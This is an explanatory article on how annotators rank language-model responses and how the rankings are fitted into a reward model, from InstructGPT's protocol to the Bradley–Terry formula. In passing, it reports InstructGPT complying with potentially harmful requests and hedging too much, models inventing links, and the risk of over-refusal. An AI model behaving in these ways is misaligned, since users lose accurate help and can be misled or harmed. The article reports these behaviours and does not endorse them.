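# Human preference rankings of AI responses and how they become a preference function

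## What is a preference ranking, and why ask people to compare responses instead of scoring them?

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of several responses to the same prompt, from best to worst. Companies that build language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, hire people called annotators to make thousands of these rankings. The companies then fit a function that predicts the rankings, and train the language model to write responses that the function scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The fitted function comes in two closely related forms. A scoring function gives each response a number, and a preference function gives the probability that an annotator would prefer one response to another.

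Take the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." In January 2022 OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* used it to show the difference between GPT-3, an older model, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Suppose an annotator sees these four candidate responses:

- **A.** People went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see. (This is InstructGPT's answer, shortened.)
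- **B.** An accurate paragraph about Apollo 11, full of terms like "lunar module" and "orbital rendezvous".
- **C.** A cheerful little story in which the astronauts find a rabbit living on the moon.
- **D.** No explanation at all, just more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a 6 year old, explain evolution to a 6 year old. (This is GPT-3's answer, also shortened.)

Responses B and C and the following ranking are invented. The annotator puts A first, then B (true, but too hard for a child), then C (readable, but false), then D. Her ranking settles six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. It doesn't show whether A beat B narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether any of the four is good. A second annotator, perhaps one with a six-year-old at home, might well rank C above B.

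### What an ordering can tell you

Decision theorists describe judgements like these with a preference relation. $A \succsim B$ means "this person finds A at least as good as B". If $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not, she strictly prefers A, written $A \succ B$. If both hold, she is indifferent. The relation is complete if, for any two responses A and B, at least one of $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim A$ holds. It is transitive if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$ together imply $A \succsim C$.

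Real people can fail on both counts. An annotator may have no settled view about whether a dull true answer is better than a charming false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness is automatic if "preference" just means choice, since a person who must choose will choose something. A form with no "can't say" button likewise produces an answer for every pair, whether or not the annotator had an opinion.

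The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a counterexample to transitivity using Christmas ornaments. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 only for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball, so her preferences run in a circle. An annotator comparing responses that differ in accuracy, tone and length could also form a circle if she judges the pairs separately, but not if she sorts all the responses into one list. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives a simpler example, in which someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No ordering fits all three choices, though each looks fine alone.

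A finite set of responses has a scoring function $u$, with $u(A) \ge u(B)$ precisely when $A \succsim B$, if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. When it is, one such function scores each response by the number of responses it is at least as good as, counting itself. In the moon example, A gets 4, B gets 3, C gets 2 and D gets 1. If $A \succsim B$, transitivity makes A at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower. If the preference is strict, A's count also includes A itself and B's does not, so A's count is higher. Completeness ensures that every pair is ranked. Conversely, the order of numbers is always complete and transitive, so no scoring function can reproduce circular preferences.

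But the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 are only one choice among infinitely many. If $f$ is any strictly increasing function, then $f(u(A)) \ge f(u(B))$ exactly when $u(A) \ge u(B)$, so the rescaled scores represent the same ordering. For example, we could square the scores to get 16, 9, 4, 1, or replace them with 100, 99, 98, −1000. Information that stays the same under every such rescaling is called ordinal, and it covers only which response is better. Cardinal information also includes how much better it is.

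The distinction matters as soon as anyone takes an average. Suppose two language models answer the moon prompt. The steady one returns B or C with equal probability, and the erratic one returns A or D, also with equal probability. Which is better on average?

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Steady model's average | Erratic model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
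| 4, 3, 2, −10 | 2.5 | −3 |

All three rows agree perfectly with the annotator's ranking, and they give three different verdicts. Her ranking simply does not contain the answer.

Economists' standard method for measuring the distances is to offer people gambles, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If an annotator is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of D, then B's score is three quarters of the way from D's to A's. This determines the scores except for the zero point and the unit, so $u$ and $a \cdot u + b$ (with $a$ positive) are interchangeable. A ranking involves no gambles, so RLHF infers the distances mostly from how often people pick one response over another, using a statistical model in which people pick the higher-scoring response more often when the gap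 in scores is larger.

### Where the ranking goes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by annotators, then sampled several responses to each prompt, mostly from the resulting model. Annotators from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the rankings. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they trained the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as something that acts and earns rewards. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.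 A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, where the reward model's scores may become unreliable. Developers can then sample from the new policy, collect new rankings and repeat the process.

RLHF worked well enough that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool where a program can't check the answers, such as for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

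Policy training pushes up the average score over prompts and sampled answers, but a ranking alone doesn't determine that average.

### Why not just ask for a score?

Marks out of ten would directly show how much better people think one response is than another, so we wouldn't have to infer this from their choices.

OpenAI researchers tried asking people for absolute scores early on, but switched to comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They explain in a footnote that people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. The footnote gives no figures for either claim. A comparison carries less information than an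 accurate score would, but the researchers were betting that they couldn't get accurate scores. One plausible reason is that an annotator has to remember what a 7 meant yesterday to score consistently today, while comparing two texts requires only the texts themselves.

By 1909, the economist Vilfredo Pareto had argued that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should only ask which option people prefer. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that researchers could use such comparisons to build a scale by having people judge items two at a time. The more consistently people prefer one item to another, the farther above the other it sits on the scale. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model of paired comparisons that RLHF still uses. Elo ratings in chess apply the same idea, using the gap between two players'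 ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

### The video-clip experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to modern neural networks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, but hid the real reward (the robot's measured progress or the game score) from them. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that she could not compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers discarded the "cannot compare" answers, so every comparison used to train the reward model recorded either a preference or a tie. Annotators kept judging new clips while the reward model learned to predict their choices and the agent learned to earn the predicted reward.

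Most of the annotators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison.

| Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 |
| Teaching a one-legged robot to backflip | 900 |

With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback beat a standard agent trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained on feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

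The backflip result best shows why the method is useful. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, and a person can hardly demonstrate one with a one-legged robot's body, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. The researchers made those 900 judgements themselves in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also explained that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and Ziegler's team gave the same reason two years later. Christiano's team then tested how well a system learned from each kind of feedback, using a program in place of the human. The program reported either which clip had earned more true reward or how much each had earned. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the amounts were hard to predict.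 On Atari, where the researchers had in effect reduced rewards to their sign, neither method was consistently better.

This is decent evidence that a reward model can learn from comparisons about as well as from scores, and sometimes better. It isn't evidence about people, because a program applies a scoring scale the same way every time. Both papers based the claim that human scores are less consistent than human comparisons on the researchers' own experience. Later researchers measured the difference.

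### Three problems

The harder parts of this remained with language models, but one part became easier because all the candidate responses answer the same prompt, whereas the video clips generally began from different situations.

Annotators rank responses, but the pipeline needs a numerical score for each one, with meaningful differences between scores. Converting rankings into scores requires added assumptions, and different assumptions can produce different scores from the same rankings.

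The orderings are also unreliable. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. The problem is worse with text. In their 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses to their own tasks and agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Annotators also take shortcuts. The study's summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

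Some disagreements between annotators are not mistakes. The annotator who likes the rabbit and the one who likes the orbital rendezvous may both be consistent, but a single scoring function has to place B above C, below it, or level with it. Averaging their scores assumes that one person's point is worth the same as another's, which rankings can't establish even when they are identical. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the difficulty to the use of reinforcement learning, which was developed for problems with one clearly defined goal, while RLHF combines many people's preferences into one function. OpenAI conceded in its 2022 post that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group, whose preferences it said should then count for more.

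## How do annotators rank a set of responses in practice?

OpenAI described its InstructGPT project in enough detail to follow a single prompt from the customer who typed it to the finished ranking.

### One prompt, four to nine responses

Of the 33,207 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model, customers typed 26,584 into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, which displayed a notice that OpenAI might train on their text. Annotators wrote the other 6,623, because training the first InstructGPT models required instructions and GPT-3's customers rarely wrote any. The researchers removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at about 200 prompts and filtered out personal details. Of the customers' prompts, 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, and 11% asked for ideas.

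The researchers sample four to nine responses to a customer's prompt and send the prompt and responses to an annotator. She first has to work out what the customer wanted, without knowing who the customer was or where the response would appear. If the task is very unclear, she skips it.

Next she judges each response by itself. The screen shows the prompt beside one response, and she scores its overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Then she answers yes-or-no questions about whether the response fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, contains violent content, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgement. Earlier in the project, annotators also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

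Ranking is the last step. The annotator sees all the responses on one screen, with a column for each rank, and moves each response into a column. OpenAI's published example has five summaries of a news article and columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". OpenAI encouraged annotators to give responses of similar quality the same rank.

The researchers trained the reward model on the pairs in the ranking, leaving out ties. They used the scores and yes-or-no answers to help evaluate models. Scoring each response first may also improve the ranking, since the annotator has to read every response before comparing any. To save money, they usually had only one annotator rank each set.

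### Which response is better?

Annotators worked from written instructions. OpenAI published an excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluation, and it covers three qualities. A helpful response follows the user's intention, answers the question the user meant to ask, and is clear without rambling. A truthful response is accurate and corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because she never went to jail. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological and social harm to people, and damage to property or the environment.

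These qualities can conflict, so the instructions include rules for trading them off. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness. The annotator should put the more helpful response first only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is much more helpful.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The subject isn't a high-stakes one, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

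If two responses are about equally helpful but wrong in different ways, the annotator gives the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. If she can't tell which that is, she ties them. In borderline cases, she should ask which response she would rather get from a customer assistant.

In the moon example, these rules rank the paragraph full of terms like "orbital rendezvous" (B) above the story with the rabbit (C). C is more helpful to a six-year-old and the stakes are low, but its claim that a rabbit lives on the moon is more than slightly untrue.

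The annotators who produced the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they could properly have ranked a more helpful response above a more truthful or harmless one. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they cared most about those qualities. They hadn't done so in training because they would have had to decide which requests the model should refuse. The right answer depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones too.

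Annotators therefore judged the finished policy by different priorities from those used to train the reward model. This may help explain why InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could cause harm, a tendency the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation.

Instructions to annotators can also have side effects. OpenAI told them to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know.

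### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice text that might upset or harm someone, so they screened candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and responses that the researchers had already labelled.
2. They ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
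3. They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, and this was a way to cover many groups anyway.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 for the written responses. The researchers made the final choice by judgement.

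Requiring 75% agreement excludes careless people, along with careful people who see things differently from OpenAI's staff. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models were partly aligned to the preferences of the researchers, because they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. As a check, they hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. That is reassuring, but the gap between the models was so large that almost any group might have noticed it.

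Little is known about who the annotators were, because only 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, about four people each, and 17% were American. Nearly three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The project was almost entirely in English.

### Simpler questions, more supervision

Annotators had an easier job in OpenAI's 2019 study, where Ziegler and colleagues showed them four responses and asked only for the best one. If an annotator picks A, we learn that the annotator prefers A to B, C and D, but not how those three compare. The instructions were a few lines long. For one of the story tasks, they told annotators to choose "the most positive and happy continuation" and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. Annotators also studied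 50 to 100 examples that the researchers had judged.

Ziegler's team first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up, partly for practical reasons listed in an appendix. Good annotators often used the scale differently from one another. Many scores bunched around 7 and 8, so a lazy annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as annotators got used to the output of a changing policy.

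Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, mixed in benchmark questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the researchers wanted judgements back quickly, while the policy was still training, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers had often already been used to train the reward model.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more slowly in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent annotators large batches of comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post, and retrained the models between batches. Paid training showed new annotators the researchers' choices and the reasons for them. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, ran a chat room and office hours, and sometimes talked through disagreements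 on video calls.

In each task, the annotator read the summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what she took each one to mean, because a confusing summary can seem clear to someone who already knows the story. Then she compared them, marking on a nine-point scale how confident she was that one was better. Her instructions listed six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) roughly in order of importance. There were no firm rules for trading them off, and annotators were supposed to learn how to weigh them from practice and feedback.

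Stiennon and colleagues also worried that annotators' standards would shift over months of work. They therefore included in most batches some comparisons between summaries from an early model and summaries by the Reddit users. If annotators had begun to favour one source more than before, their standards had probably changed, but how often they preferred each source stayed roughly constant.

### Choosing during a conversation

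*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons during live chats. The annotator asks the model for help with anything she likes, sees two responses, and marks her choice on a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. She uses the middle buttons if the responses are about equally good or bad. The conversation continues from the response she chose, and typically produces about four comparisons. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike, however strong the preference.

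An annotator who writes her own prompts knows what she meant by them, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had to guess what the prompt's writer meant. But the data will be dull if her prompts are, so Bai and colleagues selected annotators by their writing. They reviewed about 20 prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge responses well.

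Anthropic's researchers had tried measuring agreement instead. Annotators who brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to tell apart, so a cutoff would have penalised some of the most useful annotators. The theory about good writers is less convincing because, in a later check, the annotators agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. They also often preferred responses containing links that didn't work, although the expanded instructions warned them that the model made links up.

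In a second version of the task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response each time, which let them push the model towards harm as far as they could. Conversations in the harmlessness data therefore moved towards worse responses, while those in the helpfulness data moved towards better ones. Bai and colleagues came to think that this mismatch made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have annotators mostly choose the better response.

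Meta used a similar protocol on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, with an average of nearly four turns per dialogue. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two different versions of the model, and graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They couldn't declare a tie. Meta collected the data in weekly batches and gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each round of training, to keep the reward model accurate.

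Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, because detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful despite being unsafe. For the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 35% of these comparisons, neither response was safe, which the annotators' choices alone would not have shown.

Annotators can also be ordinary users rather than employees or contractors. On the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), users chat with two models at once and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average. Users ask their own questions, but their visits are too brief for researchers to train them or get to know them.

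### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent protocols come from open datasets. Most still have annotators compare two responses, but researchers collect far more information about each choice.

At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers. The guidelines have annotators proceed in this order:

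1. Flag any task that they shouldn't judge, such as a request for medical, legal or financial advice.
2. Rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness.
3. Write 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness rating, without mentioning the other response.
4. Choose between the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but annotators can also answer that neither response is valid.
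5. Explain the choice in 10 to 50 words.

They could look things up with a search engine, but not use a language model.

Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest answers, but threw the pair out if those three were more than two points apart. They reasoned that such a task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This makes the dataset tidier but removes some of the questions on which people genuinely disagree.

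Wang and colleagues also found that answers varied with the company that managed the annotators. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, science and coding tasks, mostly gave answers around −2 and +2. Annotators from the translation company Translated, who judged the multilingual tasks, gave far more answers near the middle. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Researchers who pool data from several vendors can't assume that all the annotators mean the same thing by "slightly better".

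The MultiPref dataset is a smaller example of repeated judgement. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs. They compared the responses overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They picked the best of four responses in each of two to four turns and explained 44% of their choices in writing. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences differ on the same prompt.

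Its main novelty is that the researchers asked one model to write several responses together, reflecting diverse values. They did this because independent samples from a language model tend to resemble each other, and an annotator can't show a preference for a kind of answer that isn't there. To test the approach, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose responses according to particular values, then trained other models on its choices. Fine-tuning barely moved the trained models towards those values when the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied responses, the trained models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment is evidence about what a model can learn from a set of responses, not about how people choose.

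In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants rated each response on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"). The slider hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on it. After rating the responses, they picked the better one or declared a tie, the same order used in InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference. Some participants read the responses and others heard them. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred a nonsensical response to a coherent one in an attention check.

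| Protocol | Source of prompts | Responses shown | What the annotator gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Books, news articles, Reddit | 4 | The best one |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit | 2 | Confidence on a nine-point scale |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly customers | 4 to 9 | Scores, then a full ranking with ties |
| Bai and colleagues | The annotator | 2 | A choice and its strength |
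| *Llama 2* | The annotator | 2 | A forced choice and its strength |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatbot users | 2 | Ratings, then −3 to +3 without zero |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Researchers and the annotator | 4 | The best one, often with a reason |

### How many responses can one person rank?

InstructGPT's range of four to nine responses is unusually high. Ouyang and colleagues chose it to collect comparisons faster. Ziegler and colleagues had given a similar reason for showing four responses, which was that the annotator has to read and understand the prompt only once.

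How much this saves depends on the task. *Llama 2* gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In OpenAI's summarisation data, the prompt averages 336 tokens and each summary 35, so going from two summaries to four adds only 17% to the reading. In Meta's chat data, the prompt averages 31 tokens and each response 234, so going from two responses to four nearly doubles the reading, from about 500 tokens to 968, not counting earlier turns of the conversation.

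The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses an annotator has to read. Ranking $k$ responses without ties gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. At four to nine responses per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

The annotator can rank the responses without comparing every pair herself. Suppose she sorts four responses by adding them to a list one at a time. Placing the second takes one comparison, and placing the third takes at most two. Placing the fourth takes two, first with the middle response on the list and then with the one above or below it, so she makes at most five comparisons in total. No method can guarantee fewer, because four responses can come in $4! = 24$ orders, and four comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish only $2^4 = 16$ of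 them.

Nine responses can be ranked in $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders. Eighteen pairwise comparisons can distinguish only $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ of them, so an annotator may need at least 19. The best known sorting method never needs more than 19, and adding responses to the ranking one at a time by binary search takes at most 21.

| Responses | Possible orders | Pairs in the ranking | Comparisons needed in the worst case | Pairs left to inference |
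|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 36 | 19 | 17 |

A full ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but an annotator can produce it with roughly 20 judgements because the rest follow from transitivity. This is efficient if she is consistent, but if she misreads the worst response and puts it first, eight pairs are wrong, whereas a mistake in a separate pairwise comparison affects only one. The 36 pairs therefore carry less information than 36 independent judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues had to account for this when training on them.

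By the time an annotator reaches the eighth long response, she may also have only a vague memory of the second. Zhu and colleagues (2023) cite advice to compare no more than seven options at a time, and InstructGPT's largest sets had nine responses. The 1-to-7 scores probably helped, because an annotator who has already given one response a 6 and another a 2 hardly needs to compare them again. She can concentrate on responses with the same or neighbouring scores, and with nine responses and seven scores, at least two must tie. Ouyang and colleagues don't report whether rankings of nine were less reliable than rankings of four, so it's hard to say how much the larger sets reduced accuracy.

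A developer might prefer to show annotators two responses even if people could rank nine perfectly. With fewer responses per prompt, annotators can cover more prompts in the same time, and Meta chose pairs for Llama 2 mainly to get the widest variety of prompts. Pairs also suit live chat, since the conversation can continue from only one response.

For Llama 3, Meta got some rankings of three responses without making annotators read more. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), some of the data includes an edited response as well as the two originals. The edited version ranks first, the chosen response second and the rejected one third.

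## How do pairwise comparisons become a scoring function?

Disagreement among annotators helps us estimate how much better one response is than another. If every annotator chose A over B, we would know that A is better but not by how much. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A over B, and 88 in 100 choose A over C, then C is presumably further behind A than B is. The Bradley–Terry model makes this idea precise and is the usual choice for training reward models.

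### From noisy judgements to a formula

Suppose each response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, which an annotator perceives as $r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, independent for each response. She prefers $i$ to $j$ when she perceives a higher score for $i$, that is, when $r_i + \varepsilon_i > r_j + \varepsilon_j$. How often this happens depends on the gap between the hidden scores and on the distribution of the noise.

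The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. A Gumbel variable is at most $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The rest is calculus:

1. The impression of $j$ falls below $x$ with probability $F_j(x) = \exp(-e^{r_j}e^{-x})$.
2. Differentiating the same expression for $i$ gives the probability density of $i$'s impression at $x$, which is $f_i(x) = e^{r_i}e^{-x}\exp(-e^{r_i}e^{-x})$.
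3. Response $i$ wins if its impression lands at some $x$ and $j$'s lands below it. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all $x$ gives $e^{r_i}\int e^{-x}\exp\left(-(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})e^{-x}\right)dx$.
4. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty \exp\left(-(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})t\right)dt$, which equals $1/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$.

The probability that the annotator prefers $i$ is therefore

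$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the score of $i$ rises relative to the other. The score of $i$ minus the other score is the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats the other response.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about twenty justifications for the formula. One of them, from Thompson and Singh (1967), gives a reason to assume Gumbel noise. It treats an impression as arising from many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if the impression is the average of the stimuli, and typically Gumbel if it is the strongest one. Gumbel noise would therefore suit an annotator who judges a response by its most striking feature, though probably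 few developers chose the model for that reason.

In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good justified the Bradley–Terry formula without modeling noise in people's judgments. He assumed that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. The formula follows from this assumption, which is easier to check against data than the shape of the noise.

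The noise need not come from carelessness. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suppose that each annotator always gives the same answer but has a personal bias for or against each response. The randomness then comes from which annotator happens to get the task. The same formula also describes a single annotator who wavers, so if each pair gets only one judgement, nobody can tell wavering from differences in taste. (Populations with sharply divided tastes can break the model.)

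Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normal noise, so it uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. Because its units differ from Bradley–Terry's, the table shows it rescaled so that the two models agree at a gap of 1.

| Gap in scores | Better response wins (Bradley–Terry) | Better response wins (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
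| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The models differ mainly in how often they predict big upsets, and Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice they usually fit much the same scores. Telling them apart would take a great many lopsided comparisons, and an upset in one of those may just be a misclick. The sigmoid model is easier to work with. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rate chess players in the late 1920s, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

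### Forwards and backwards

In the moon landing example, suppose the clear answer A has a score of 2, the technical paragraph B has 1, and the story with the rabbit C has 0. Then A beats B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The odds are 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1 and 7.4 to 1 for a gap of 2. A gap of 1 is about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

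In practice, we estimate the scores from the choices people make. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best estimate of how far A's score is above B's is $\log(73/27) = 0.99$. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

With three responses, the model can be wrong as well as imprecise. Suppose A beats B 73 times in 100 and B beats C 73 times in 100. Scores that fit those two results would predict that A beats C about 88 times in 100. If A beats C only 73 times, no set of scores fits all three results. The best-fitting scores put A about 0.68 above B and B about 0.68 above C, which predicts that A beats B 66% of the time and C 80% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. Here, going from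 A to B to C and back to A gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.99.

The Bradley–Terry model places a demanding requirement on preference data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, but the model has only $n-1$ numbers to fit them with. For nine responses, that is 8 numbers for 36 probabilities. Even a good fit wouldn't prove that the scores measure quality. If annotators systematically favour familiar formats or short answers, the scores can represent that habit perfectly.

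### What one comparison does

To fit the scores, developers look for the values that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If an annotator preferred response $w$ (the winner) to response $l$ (the loser), the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

This loss is the negative log-likelihood, and training minimises its average over the dataset. Suppose A has a score of 2 and C has a score of 0. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator picks A and 2.13 if she picks C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this procedure is logistic regression on differences between scores.

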